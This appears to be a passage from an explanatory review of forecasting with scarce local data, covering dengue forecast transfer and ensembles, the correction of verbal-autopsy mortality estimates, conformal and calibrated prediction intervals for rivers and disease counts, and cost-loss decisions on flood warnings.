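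A country that has just started counting dengue cases has too little data to train a neural network well. In *TREA-Net*, Shukla, Panja and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for this with knowledge from Colombia and Nicaragua, which have 16 and 19 years of weekly counts.

Their method starts with two forecasts for each state, both up to eight weeks ahead. One comes from a neural network. The other comes from an epidemic model, a short equation that calculates future cases from recent cases, temperature and rainfall. A second, much smaller network receives both forecasts and the difference between them, and calculates a correction to the first. The team trained this small network on the Colombian and Nicaraguan data. In a new country they leave it unchanged and fit only two numbers:

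final forecast = neural network's forecast + γ × correction + β

Here γ sets the strength of the correction, and β moves all the forecasts up or down. With so few numbers to fit, a short local record may be enough.

The researchers tested the method in Mexico and Malaysia. They pretended that each country had only 78 or 104 weeks of records and scored the forecasts on all the later weeks. They tried five neural networks in each country, and the correction significantly reduced the error in nine of these ten settings.

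The table shows the mean absolute error in weekly cases for some of the models. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that projects a series from its past values. TiRex is a neural network pretrained on many kinds of time series. The team used it without further training on dengue.

| Model | Malaysia, 78 weeks | Malaysia, 104 weeks | Mexico, 78 weeks | Mexico, 104 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 75.7 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 96.7 |
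| Epidemic model alone | 1,334.9 | 557.2 | 72.0 | 66.7 |
| LSTM | 34.7 | 43.8 | 71.3 | 65.3 |
| LSTM with correction | 34.4 | 43.4 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| TiRex | 23.8 | 26.6 | 54.9 | 60.1 |
| TiRex with correction | 22.6 | 25.5 | 52.4 | 51.2 |

(The errors for 78 and 104 weeks aren't directly comparable, because the longer record leaves a shorter test period.)

The correction consistently reduced the error, but not by much, averaging 7.1% for TiRex and 2.4% for the LSTM. Choosing TiRex over the LSTM made a bigger difference in most cases. Without the correction, TiRex's error was 8% to 39% lower than the LSTM's.

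It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the Colombian and Nicaraguan data. Shukla and colleagues trained another version of the correction for TiRex using only the 104 weeks of local data. In Mexico, this version worked about as well as the one trained with the foreign data, with an error of 51.0 compared with 51.2. In Malaysia, the local version had an error of 26.8, slightly worse than using no correction, while the version trained with the foreign data had an error of 25.5. The direct evidence that knowledge carried over between countries is therefore an improvement of about one case a week in Malaysia.

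The main comparison leaves out persistence, the simplest baseline, which repeats the latest count. It also leaves out a baseline that predicts the usual count for the time of year. ARIMA did so badly in Mexico that beating it doesn't prove much. Without these baselines, it is hard to say whether an average error of 51 cases a week is good.

Nicaragua's and Malaysia's large expansion factors are probably not a serious problem, because the method rescales each country's forecasts to the range of its past counts, which largely cancels a constant factor. But Mexico and Malaysia only stood in for countries with new reporting systems. In a truly new system, clinics may still be joining during the first 78 weeks, so counts would rise even if dengue didn't. The two local numbers would then partly reflect the growth of the reporting system. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance data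 may contain under-reporting and changes in case definitions, and call for local validation before anyone uses the method.

### From past data to live forecasts in five countries

In *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts*, Wu, Meyer and colleagues (2025) tested dengue forecasts retrospectively in 187 locations, nearly all of them provinces of Brazil, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. They compared 11 models, including persistence and a seasonal baseline, with ensembles that combined the models' forecasts. They then ran some forecasts in real time.

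The best ensembles had an average error of 38.5% of the reported count one month ahead, 54.5% two months ahead and 62.7% three months ahead. The best single models were close behind, at about 40%, 55% and 64%. These single models were versions of vector autoregression, which predicts each province's cases from recent counts in all the country's provinces. The ensembles' main advantage was that they rarely did badly. They usually finished in the top three, while the ranking of the single models changed from place to place.

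Surprisingly, almost none of the standard, untuned models had a lower average error than persistence, although ensembles of them did.

For the live test, the team issued forecasts during 2022 and 2023 for provinces in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Thailand and Panama. The models now had to work with incomplete counts, and the team later scored the forecasts against the most recent counts. In Sergipe, a state in Brazil, the counts available at the time clearly differed from the later ones.

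The ensembles still did well. A weighted ensemble of four models finished in the top three 3,318 times, compared with 2,989 for vector autoregression. But vector autoregression had the most top-three finishes in eight of the 20 combinations of country and lead time, more than any other model, while the ensemble had the most in seven. Most models made the top three more often than persistence, except in one-month forecasts for Colombia and Mexico.

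Combining models therefore also had an advantage on live data, which is good evidence for using an ensemble. The results don't show how much accuracy the forecasts lost, because the two tests used different models, countries, years and error measures. Wu and colleagues used the most complete counts for the retrospective test, so 38.5% probably underestimates the error in live use. They could measure the loss by rerunning the 2022 and 2023 forecasts with the completed counts and comparing the errors.

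### Deaths without a diagnosis

Deaths are harder to overlook than mild infections, but in many countries most people die outside hospital and no doctor records the cause. Health workers there conduct a verbal autopsy, interviewing relatives about the person's symptoms and medical history, and an algorithm then assigns a cause of death. *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* (Fiksel, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) reports that verbal autopsy is the major source of information on causes for 90% of child deaths worldwide.

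The InSilicoVA algorithm calculates how likely the reported symptoms are under each cause of death. EAVA follows rules written by medical experts and, if several causes fit, chooses the one highest on a fixed list. Both algorithms often assign the wrong cause to individual deaths, since malaria and pneumonia can both cause fever and trouble breathing in children.

To measure the errors, researchers need data on deaths that have both an interview and a reliable diagnosis. The Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance network (CHAMPS) collects such data at a few sites in Africa and South Asia. As *Introducing Minimally Invasive Tissue Sampling to Ascertain Cause of Death in Children* explains, staff approach the family within 24 to 36 hours of a child's death and ask permission to take small samples of tissue and body fluids. Laboratories examine the samples, and a panel of experts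 decides on the cause. This diagnosis is a much better reference than an interview alone, although Fiksel and colleagues put its agreement with full autopsies at about 75%.

### Correcting the share of deaths from malaria

The CHAMPS results can correct a national total even though they can't correct the cause assigned to any particular child. Let *p* be the true share of deaths from malaria and *q* the share that the algorithm assigns to malaria. Its sensitivity *s* is the share of malaria deaths that it recognises. Its false-positive rate *f* is the share of other deaths that it wrongly assigns to malaria. Then

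*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

If the algorithm assigns 45% of deaths to malaria, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, the true share is (0.45 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30. In 1,000 deaths, 300 would then be from malaria. The algorithm would correctly identify 240 of these and wrongly assign 210 of the other 700 to malaria, for a total of 450, or 45%.

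If the sensitivity of 0.8 comes from another country and the local value is 0.7, the true share is 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 37.5%. A health ministry that used 0.8 would underestimate malaria deaths by a fifth.

The correction also magnifies random error. Dividing by *s* − *f*, which is 0.5 here, gives the corrected share a margin of error twice that of *q*. If the sensitivity were 0.4, the margin would be ten times that of *q*. The formula can also give an impossible answer, such as a negative share when *q* is lower than *f*.

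A team mapping crops could check random points across the country, and prediction-powered inference also needs a random sample. Tissue sampling is too demanding to do at random sites, because it requires good laboratories and the family's consent soon after the death. The correction therefore relies on error rates from a few sites. Malaria doesn't have to be as common at those sites as in the whole country, because *s* and *f* are calculated separately for malaria deaths and other deaths. But interviews about malaria deaths have to produce similar answers wherever the deaths occur.

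In this two-cause version, the false-positive rate *f* depends on the mix of other causes, because an algorithm will confuse pneumonia with malaria more often than it confuses an injury with malaria. Researchers avoid this problem by using a table with a separate error rate for each pair of true and assigned causes, which makes 49 entries for seven causes. The researchers then solve the equations together with a statistical model that keeps every cause's share between 0% and 100%.

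### What changed in Mozambique

Mozambique has a national programme that records deaths in 700 areas of about 300 households each, most of them outside hospital. Fiksel and colleagues applied the correction to its interviews from 2018 to 2021, combining the results of InSilicoVA and EAVA. They took the error rates from 426 deaths of children aged 1 to 59 months and 614 deaths of newborns in the CHAMPS network, though they left out the South African newborns and some deaths with inconclusive results. The main changes were:

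| Age group and cause | Share before correction | Share after correction | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, malaria | 14% | 27% | 19% to 33% |
| Children, pneumonia | 19% | Under 10% | 5% to 12% |
| Newborns, infection | 49% | 62% | 54% to 69% |
| Newborns, prematurity | 23% | 8% | 6% to 12% |

Malaria's share almost doubled because the algorithms missed many malaria deaths. InSilicoVA classified only 44% of malaria deaths correctly and assigned another 23% to pneumonia, which helps explain why pneumonia's share fell.

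These changes are large enough to alter a health ministry's priorities, but there is little independent evidence to check them against. The researchers found that the corrected shares fitted the combined Mozambican and CHAMPS data better than the uncorrected ones. A better fit is expected if the CHAMPS error rates apply in Mozambique's villages, but it can't show that they do.

Gilbert, Fiksel and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates*, extended the method to deaths with more than one cause and attributed 10% of newborn deaths to prematurity. Two earlier estimates, neither corrected for the algorithms' errors, were 35% and 48%. They were also based on different data and methods, so the correction may not explain the whole difference. Gilbert and colleagues recommend seeking confirmation, for example in health facilities'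 records, before moving resources from one disease to another.

### Borrowed error rates

Both of these studies pooled the CHAMPS results from several countries, which assumes that an algorithm makes the same errors in all of them. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues, 2023) found that the errors differ between countries, but it had data on only 570 newborn deaths from six countries. With five causes, each country's table has 25 entries, which leaves fewer than four deaths per entry on average. Estimating each country separately would avoid the bias from pooling, but the estimates would be very uncertain.

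They dealt with this by looking for a pattern in the errors. In their simplest model, the algorithm either identifies the cause of death from the symptoms or picks a cause using fixed probabilities. Suppose it identifies 40% of newborn infection deaths and, when it fails, picks prematurity half of the time. It then assigns 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of infection deaths to prematurity. Because the same probabilities apply whatever the true cause, the model needs 9 numbers for five causes instead of 20. The full version allows each country's error rates to differ from this pattern as far as its data justify.

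Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues applied this method to 1,379 newborn deaths and 1,080 deaths of older children in seven countries (*Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, 2026). EAVA's sensitivity for newborn infections other than pneumonia ranged from 6% in South Africa to 31% in Kenya.

A difference of this size can ruin a correction. Suppose an algorithm assigns 10% of newborn deaths to infection and has a false-positive rate of 3%. With Kenya's sensitivity, the corrected share is 0.07 ÷ 0.28 = 25%. With South Africa's, it is 0.07 ÷ 0.03 = 233%, which is impossible.

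The low sensitivity is partly because EAVA goes down a fixed list of causes and assigns the first one that fits. Of 61 newborns who had died of infection, 37 met its criteria for sepsis, a severe infection of the blood. It assigned sepsis to only two of them, because the other 35 also met the criteria for a cause higher on the list, such as prematurity or pneumonia. The sensitivity will therefore be lower where more babies are born early, even if infections cause the same symptoms everywhere.

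EAVA's error rates also depend on how complete the interviews are. EAVA can recognise a death from lack of oxygen at birth only if the interview records how soon the baby first cried. For deaths from this cause that EAVA wrongly assigned to prematurity, the answer was missing in 7 of 20 interviews in Kenya and 11 of 17 in South Africa. Better training for interviewers could change the error rates within a year, and older CHAMPS results would then give the wrong correction even in the same country.

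The researchers combined three algorithms and used error rates estimated for Mozambique. This raised the estimated share of the country's newborn deaths caused by infection (again excluding pneumonia) from 26% to 58%, with an interval of 47% to 68%, and lowered the share caused by prematurity from 29% to 12%. Both changes are in the same direction as in the earlier correction, but this is only weak confirmation because the two studies share much of their data.

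Pramanik and colleagues report that their country-specific estimates were 34% to 38% closer to the error rates observed in newborns than pooled estimates were. However, they made this comparison on the same deaths they had used to fit the model, and a more flexible model nearly always fits such data better. A better test of borrowing information across countries would be to withhold one country's tissue samples, predict its error rates from the other six countries, and compare the predictions with the observed rates.

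Many countries will have to borrow in this way. *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that supplies one set of error rates for all countries outside the original seven. These are centred on the pooled rates but have wider uncertainty, to allow for differences between countries.

One of the paper's examples depends on two assumptions about error rates. Doctors, not an algorithm, had assigned causes to 299 newborn deaths in India. No error rates were available for doctors, so the researchers used those of EAVA, an algorithm that follows similar reasoning. They also had no rates for tetanus, so they treated it as part of the larger group of infections that EAVA often misses. The correction raised tetanus deaths from 17 to 27. But tetanus causes distinctive muscle spasms, so doctors probably miss it less often than other infections, and some of the ten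 added deaths may have had other causes.

CHAMPS has since added sites in Nigeria and Pakistan, so researchers could test the borrowed rates directly by comparing the software's predictions for "other" countries with the errors they observe at the new sites. They would learn most by doing this before adding the new deaths to the pooled data.

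## Checking stated uncertainty in unfamiliar places

It is sensible to widen the uncertainty on borrowed error rates, but someone still has to check that it is wide enough. Any model that gives a range around its best estimate needs the same check, especially when people use it in an unfamiliar place.

### Coverage, noise and ignorance

A single miss doesn't show that a model's 90% intervals are bad, because one in ten should miss. A tester has to collect many intervals and calculate their coverage, the share that contain the measured flow. Coverage is one check of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events occur. Flood probabilities need a similar check. About a fifth of the days on which a model gives a 20% chance of a flood should have one.

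Good coverage is of little use if the intervals are very wide. A model could achieve exactly 90% coverage by giving a range from zero to infinity on nine days out of ten and a range certain to miss on the tenth. Testers therefore report either the width alongside coverage or a single score that adds a penalty for misses to the width.

A prediction interval has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. The first, which statisticians call aleatoric, is noise from anything that affects the river but isn't in the model's inputs. For example, a day's rain raises a small river more if it falls in two hours than if it falls steadily, and daily totals don't show which happened. More training data of the same kind wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. The second kind, called epistemic, comes from gaps in the training data. If no training river resembles the new one, many different relations between rain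 and flow would fit the training data equally well, and the model has learned only one of them. Records from similar rivers would reduce this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is nearly always greater for an unfamiliar river than for a familiar one, though the noise may be no greater.

### Where the intervals come from

Some networks output a probability distribution instead of a single number. Both of Google's flood models predict what Cohen and colleagues describe as a mixture of asymmetric Laplace distributions. Each of these distributions has a sharp peak and falls away exponentially on both sides, faster on one side than the other, so it can describe a river whose flow might be slightly lower than expected or much higher. A mixture is a weighted sum of several of them. For example, if a storm may or may not reach a basin, the network could put 80% of the probability around a peak at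 100 cubic metres per second and 20% around one at 400.

The network is trained to give the measured flows as high a probability as possible. A narrow distribution scores well if the measured flow falls within it and very badly if not, so the network learns to widen its distributions on days when its errors tend to be large. The width mostly captures noise. On a new kind of river, the width is itself a prediction learned from rivers elsewhere, and it can be as wrong as the best estimate. Cohen and colleagues do not report coverage for gauged or withheld basins, but they have released the code for training both models, so an outside team could measure it.

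The other common way to produce intervals is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights and use the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The idea is that the predictions will be similar where the training data determine the answer and will differ where they don't.

### Ten networks in western Canada

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, tested this idea on 269 undammed catchments in British Columbia and Alberta. They trained an LSTM ten times on flows from 1980 to 2005, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data, and tested it on flows from 2013 to 2022. The model performs well, with a median NSE of 0.75.

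For each group of days, they divided the standard deviation of the actual errors by the spread of the ten predictions. The ratio should be about 1 if the spread reflects the whole error. The last column below shows how often a 90% interval calculated from the spread would contain the measured flow, assuming the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

| Measured flow | Error ÷ spread | Approximate coverage |
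|---|---|---|
| All but the highest tenth | 2.1 | 57% |
| Above the 90th percentile of 1980–2005 | 5.65 | 23% |
| Above the 99th percentile | 10.4 | 13% |
| Above the highest flow of 1980–2005 | 17.9 | 7% |

Sorting the days by measured flow makes the pattern look somewhat worse than it is for a forecaster, since a day can end up in the top group partly because the river rose more than the networks predicted. Gallant and Wilson therefore also sorted the days by predicted flow, which is all a forecaster has. Sorted this way, the ratio rose from 2.1 in the lowest tenth to 4.3 in the highest. So 4.3 is the better guide for someone looking at a high forecast, while 17.9 is the ratio for the 603 daily flows that broke a river's earlier record.

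Part of the ratio comes from noise, which the spread doesn't include because each network predicts only a single value. Gauge errors also contribute, since agencies have to extrapolate when they convert very high water levels into flows. Gallant and Wilson estimate that these errors are typically 10% to 20% at high flows, too small to explain such a steep rise. They advise paying more attention to how the ratio grows than to its exact size.

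The error increased roughly as the spread to the power of 1.3, so when the spread was ten times as large, the error was about twenty times as large. The simplest repair, multiplying every spread by the same number, can't correct this because a multiplier that suits ordinary days is too small for floods.

The spread did rank the days well. Dropping the 10% of days with the widest spread cut the root mean square error of the rest by 71%, and a perfect ranking would have cut it by 86%. However, dropping the same share of days by highest predicted flow cut it by 65%, so the spread adds only a little to the obvious rule that errors are larger when rivers are high. A forecaster can use the spread to decide which predictions to treat with caution, but not to work out how far the river might exceed them.

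### Why shared errors don't show up as disagreement

The error of each network has two parts:

error of network *m* = *b* + *d*ₘ

Here *b* is the error that all the networks share, and *d*ₘ is the part that comes from network *m*'s random start. Subtracting one network's prediction from another's removes *b*, so the spread depends only on the *d* terms.

Suppose five networks predict 290, 295, 300, 305 and 310 cubic metres per second, and the river carries 500. The standard deviation of the predictions is about 8, but their average is wrong by 200. The cause may be a storm missing from the rainfall data that every network received. The spread would have been the same if the storm had never happened and the river had carried 300. Shared errors distort triple collocation estimates in the same way.

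All 269 catchments had contributed flow records to the training data, so this tested unfamiliar flows only on rivers the networks had been trained on. The spread may well widen on an ungauged river. But the networks would still share the same rainfall data, basin attributes and gaps in their training set, so there is little reason to expect the spread to grow as much as the error.

### Intervals from errors the model has already made

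Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets the width of an interval from errors on data that the model didn't train on. Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, describe the standard version, split conformal prediction. To make 90% intervals for new rivers, a developer would:

1. Set aside some gauged rivers and train the model on the others.
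2. Run the model on the rivers set aside, and record the size of each error, ignoring whether it was too high or too low. These are the calibration errors.
3. Sort the *m* calibration errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position 0.9 × (*m* + 1), rounded up.
4. Give each new prediction an interval of plus or minus that error.

With 99 calibration errors, the developer takes the 90th smallest. With nine, the position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the developer takes the largest error. With eight, the position is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth error, so the interval has to be infinite.

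Nine calibration errors are enough because, if the new river is like the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest error. The new river's flow falls outside the interval when its error is the largest, so the chance of that is one in ten. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors or the quality of the model, since a poor model gets wide intervals, but the errors must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely.

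Nine errors are still very few. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of nine that the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky set may contain only small errors. About 13% of all sets of nine would give intervals that cover less than 80% of new rivers (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). With 99 errors, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The errors should also come from different rivers, because 365 daily errors from one river provide little information about any other river.

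In this version every river gets an interval of the same width, which can't suit both a stream and the Amazon. A developer can instead divide each calibration error by the model's stated spread, find the 90% point of these ratios, and multiply each new spread by it. This helps when the spread ranks errors well. But the multiplier is the same for all days, so if errors grow faster than the spread, as they did in western Canada, the intervals will be too narrow in floods. Overall coverage would barely reveal this, because floods are such a small share of days that a model could miss every one and still have 90% coverage. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular input and doesn't control extrapolation beyond the calibration data.

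### Weighting the calibration errors

The guarantee of conformal prediction assumes that gauged and ungauged rivers are alike, which they rarely are. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to such cases by giving more weight to calibration errors from underrepresented kinds of places.

Let *w*(*x*) be how common basins with attributes *x* are in the new region, divided by how common they are among the calibration gauges. For a new basin with attributes *x*, the calibration error from gauge *i* gets the weight

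*w*(*x*ᵢ) ÷ (Σ *w*(*x*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*))

where the sum covers all the calibration gauges. The remaining weight, *w*(*x*) ÷ (Σ *w*(*x*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*)), goes to an imaginary error of infinity, which stands for the unknown error at the new basin. The developer adds up the weights from the smallest error upwards and stops when they reach 90%. The error at that point sets the width.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the weighting with two groups, and rivers provide a similar example. Suppose 90 of 100 calibration basins are wet, with errors below 20% of their average flow, and the other 10 are dry, with errors of 30%, 40% and so on up to 120%. Half of the basins in the region that needs forecasts are dry. Each wet error then has a *w* of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56, and each dry error has a *w* of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5.

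| | Interval | Expected coverage, wet | Expected coverage, dry | Expected coverage, region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | ±30% | About 100% | 9% | 55% |
| Weighted | ±110% | About 100% | 82% | 91% |

Weighting restores coverage for the region as a whole, but coverage in the dry basins is still too low. A developer who needs 90% coverage there can use only the ten errors from the dry basins, which are just enough to set a 90% interval. The interval for those basins is then ±120%.

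Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the test data when it resembled the calibration data, but only 82.2% after they deliberately shifted it. Weighting the intervals brought coverage back to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between trials, however, because the weighted errors contained only as much information as a smaller sample. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group needs a weight of about 21. A guarantee that scales with the largest weight is then only as strong as it would be with a calibration set about 21 times smaller.

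The researchers knew the right weights because they had created the shift themselves. Developers usually have to estimate them, and *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) notes that this requires either knowing how the two sets of inputs are distributed or having a separate sample from the new region. For rivers, this is easier than it sounds because the sample needs only basin attributes, which maps provide even for ungauged basins.

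### When the new region has no counterpart

Suppose only four of the 100 calibration basins in the example were dry. For a new dry basin, the imaginary infinite error would then get one ninth of the weight. The real errors would together get less than 90%, so the interval would have to be infinite. With no dry calibration basins, computing *w*(*x*) would mean dividing by zero, and no choice of weights could help.

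An infinite interval is useless to a planner, but it is the correct result when there is no evidence. A finite interval that only looks well supported is more dangerous. If a developer caps the largest weights to keep the intervals finite, the width of the intervals for dry basins will come almost entirely from wet basins.

Sen and Saha ran into both problems in a simulation where all the calibration points lay in a small patch far from the places that needed predictions. One method gave more weight to calibration points near each of those places. Its intervals were infinite at 25% of the places, and the finite intervals contained the true value 87.6% of the time, below the intended 90%.

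Weighting also assumes that places with the same inputs have the same range of outcomes, so it can't allow for irrigation or anything else that the inputs leave out.

### Coverage one region at a time

A developer can test all of these methods by withholding one region at a time, using data from the other regions to make intervals for it, and recording its coverage separately. An average can hide poor coverage in one region. For example, nine regions with 93.3% coverage and one with 60% average about 90%.

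Sen and Saha checked the stated uncertainty of air pollution predictions, using 2022 average fine-particle levels at 723 monitors in the United States. Their own method predicts part of the error at a new place from the errors at nearby monitors, then builds a conformal interval around the remaining error. When they withheld monitors at random, the intervals covered 89.8% of the withheld measurements. When they withheld each of 49 state-level regions in turn, average coverage fell only to 87.9%.

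That small loss concealed large differences between regions. Sen and Saha looked more closely at the 19 regions with at least 16 monitors. They used half of each region's monitors to compare the size of the local errors with the calibration errors, and the other half to measure coverage:

| Regions, grouped by size of local errors | Local errors relative to calibration errors | Predicted coverage | Measured coverage |
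|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 7 | 0.60 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Middle 6 | 0.93 | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Highest 6 | 1.38 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The predictions are calculated for errors that follow a bell curve, where a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If the local errors are 1.38 times as large as expected, the same interval extends only 1.645 ÷ 1.38 = 1.19 local standard deviations either side and contains about 77% of the values.

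A small local sample can show whether a model's prediction intervals are too narrow, even if the sample is much too small to train a model. A survey team could check intervals for crop yields by weighing the grain from a few dozen randomly chosen fields. Intervals for floods are harder to check because a temporary gauge might record only a season of ordinary flows, and intervals that are nearly right for those can still be far too narrow in a flood.

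It isn't safe to guess where a model will do badly. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a model that classifies land use from satellite images and gives a set of possible labels instead of an interval. The sets contained the right label 88.6% of the time, against a target of 90%. This coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania but lower in Asia and Europe, although the model had trained on images from all five regions.

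*Joint distribution of upstream runoff governs downstream river-discharge prediction uncertainty* (Ruparell, Hascoet and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage at 793 river gauges in Japan, using ten-part cross-validation that withheld whole river basins. One of the two networks outputs an average and a spread for each day's flow. The other takes random numbers as an extra input and produces a different flow for each draw.

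Both networks had a median NSE of 0.87, which is excellent for withheld basins. But the first network's 90% intervals covered only 78% of days at the median gauge, and less than 28% at the worst 5% of gauges. For the second network, these figures were 68% and 23%. A planner who judged either model by its NSE would not have known that its intervals covered too few days.

Japan is also a favourable place for such a test. Its rainfall data come from radar corrected with rain gauges, and the researchers kept only rivers that are predictable from the weather and little affected by dams. Coverage could easily be worse in a basin like the Limpopo. The figures don't show how much of the shortfall comes from withholding the basins, because they include no comparison with basins the networks had trained on.

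### Dengue intervals that miss outbreaks

Conditions can also become unfamiliar without any change of place. Goswami, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Memory Reservoir Computing for Data-Scarce Dengue Forecasting*, made 90% conformal intervals for dengue cases in nine places. Their models are echo state networks, which keep their internal connections at random values and train only the last layer, so they can learn from short records. Two of the three versions have an added long-term memory, one using a fractional filter and the other using wavelets (a way of smoothing the data). These are some of the coverage figures for the longest forecasts:

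| Place | Basic network | With wavelet memory | With fractional memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | 8% | 67% | 67% |
| Colombia | 44% | 44% | 83% |
| Hong Kong | 42% | 92% | 92% |
| Philippines | 75% | 92% | 92% |
| San Juan | 50% | 67% | 52% |
| Venezuela | 58% | 44% | 88% |

Goswami and colleagues call their intervals calibrated, but only 5 of the 27 combinations of place and model reached 90% coverage. The fractional version did best overall. Some of the figures are very rough, since 8%, 42%, 67% and 92% are all close to multiples of one twelfth and may come from just 12 months of testing. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain coverage as low as 8%.

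The likely cause is that the calibration errors came from an earlier period. If that period was quiet, its errors were small, and the intervals will be too narrow when an outbreak begins. In Bangkok, the basic network's intervals were 1,270 cases wide on average, but their Winkler score was 34,511. For a 90% interval, this score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside. The reported case counts therefore fell about 1,660 cases outside the intervals on average, counting those inside as zero.

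Narrower intervals are an improvement only if coverage doesn't fall. Shukla and colleagues transferred dengue forecasts from Colombia and Nicaragua to other countries, and report that their eight-week-ahead intervals became 29.6% narrower in Mexico while maintaining coverage. As with every dengue interval here, coverage is measured against reported cases, not infections.

### Adding up uncertain rivers

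Some river models predict the runoff from many small areas and then add it up as the water moves downstream. The uncertainty of the total depends on whether the errors in those areas occur together. For *n* areas whose errors have the same standard deviation *σ*, and a correlation *ρ* between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

*σ* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the errors in 100 small areas each have standard deviation *σ* and are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), the standard deviation of their sum is 10*σ*, because most of the errors cancel out. If all the errors rise and fall together (*ρ* = 1), it is 100*σ*. A model can therefore have perfect intervals for every small area and still misstate the uncertainty of the total by a factor of ten.

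Ruparell and colleagues tested both extremes in Japan, using a model that produces a set of possible flows for each small area. When they matched flows from different areas at random, which treats the errors as unrelated, the first network's median coverage downstream was 36%. When they matched high flows with high and low with low, it was 77%, almost the same as when the network predicted the whole basin at once. The median NSE was 0.84 either way, because the matching hardly affects the average of the possible flows.

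The effect was small on the Hazama river, which has four upstream gauges, and severe on the Kitakami, which has 235. In one year on the Kitakami, all the randomly matched possibilities were above the measured flow. Matching high values with high values gave a range that included the measured flow but was too wide, because errors at opposite ends of a large basin don't always occur together.

The right correlation depends on what causes the errors. If rain gauges catch too little rain everywhere, the model will predict too little water in every area. But if the rainfall data give only an average for two neighbouring valleys, and a storm hits just one of them, the model will predict too little water in that valley and too much in the other, and the errors will partly cancel. Ruparell and colleagues expect high-with-high matching to work less well in tropical and semi-arid climates, where local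 storms bring much of the rain. They suggest estimating the correlations from past errors, which requires gauges.

Google's models don't have this problem for a single river because they predict the flow out of each basin directly. A relief agency would still face it when estimating the chance of several rivers flooding in the same week, since separate forecasts don't show how their errors are related.

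Forecasts of national disease totals have the same weakness. In *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, Huang (2026) forecast weekly cases of four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures using a neural network that outputs a probability distribution for each count. The forecast for each prefecture uses past cases in neighbouring ones, but the model treats the remaining errors in different prefectures as unrelated. Its 95% intervals for the national totals contained the true value in only 81% to 92% of weeks.

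Even a very weak correlation between the errors could cause this. With 47 prefectures of equal size and a correlation of 0.02, the formula gives a standard deviation for the total that is 39% larger than if the errors were unrelated. A 95% interval that ignored the correlation would cover the total in about 84% of weeks. A correlation this small is almost impossible to detect by comparing two prefectures, so a ministry that plans to use national totals should measure the coverage of the totals themselves.

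## How operators decide a forecast is good enough to act on

A ministry that has measured how large its forecast errors tend to be still has to decide whether to act on a given warning. That decision depends on the action as well as the forecast, because a warning that is usually wrong can still justify a cheap precaution.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an action costs *C* and avoids a loss of *L* if the flood comes. If *p* is the chance that a flood follows the warning, acting saves *pL* on average and costs *C* every time. It therefore pays when

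*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

The precision from a past test, meaning the share of warnings followed by a flood, is a natural estimate of *p*. When Li and colleagues rescored Google's first global flood model, its precision for 10-year floods was 32% under Google's rules and 7% under their own stricter ones. To justify acting, the loss avoided has to be at least about 3 times the cost at 32% precision (1 ÷ 0.32) and about 14 times the cost at 7%. Both precision figures come from same-day estimates, so the precision of a warning that leaves time to act is probably lower.

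Here are some invented figures for a riverside village:

| Action | Cost | Loss avoided if the flood comes | Chance of a flood needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message to every household | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Moving grain and livestock uphill | $5,000 | $30,000 | 17% |
| Evacuating the village for a week | $60,000 | $150,000 | 40% |

At a precision of 32%, the village should send the messages and move the grain and animals, but not evacuate. At 7%, it should only send the messages.

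Recall isn't part of the rule, because the rule applies to one warning at a time, but it does affect how much the warnings save over the years. Under Google's rules, the model caught 34% of 10-year floods and issued about 1.06 warnings per flood. Moving the grain and livestock at every warning would save 0.34 × $30,000 − 1.06 × $5,000, or $4,900 per flood. A perfect forecast would save $25,000, so the village gets only about a fifth of the possible benefit, though this is still more than it would get with no warnings.

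Precision can be a poor estimate of *p*. A warning counts as a false alarm if the flood that follows is slightly too small to be a 10-year flood, but that flood may still drown the livestock. A model that gives a new probability every day would be more useful, since the village could act at 40% and wait at 10%. The village should do this only if calibration tests on similar rivers have shown that the probabilities are about right.

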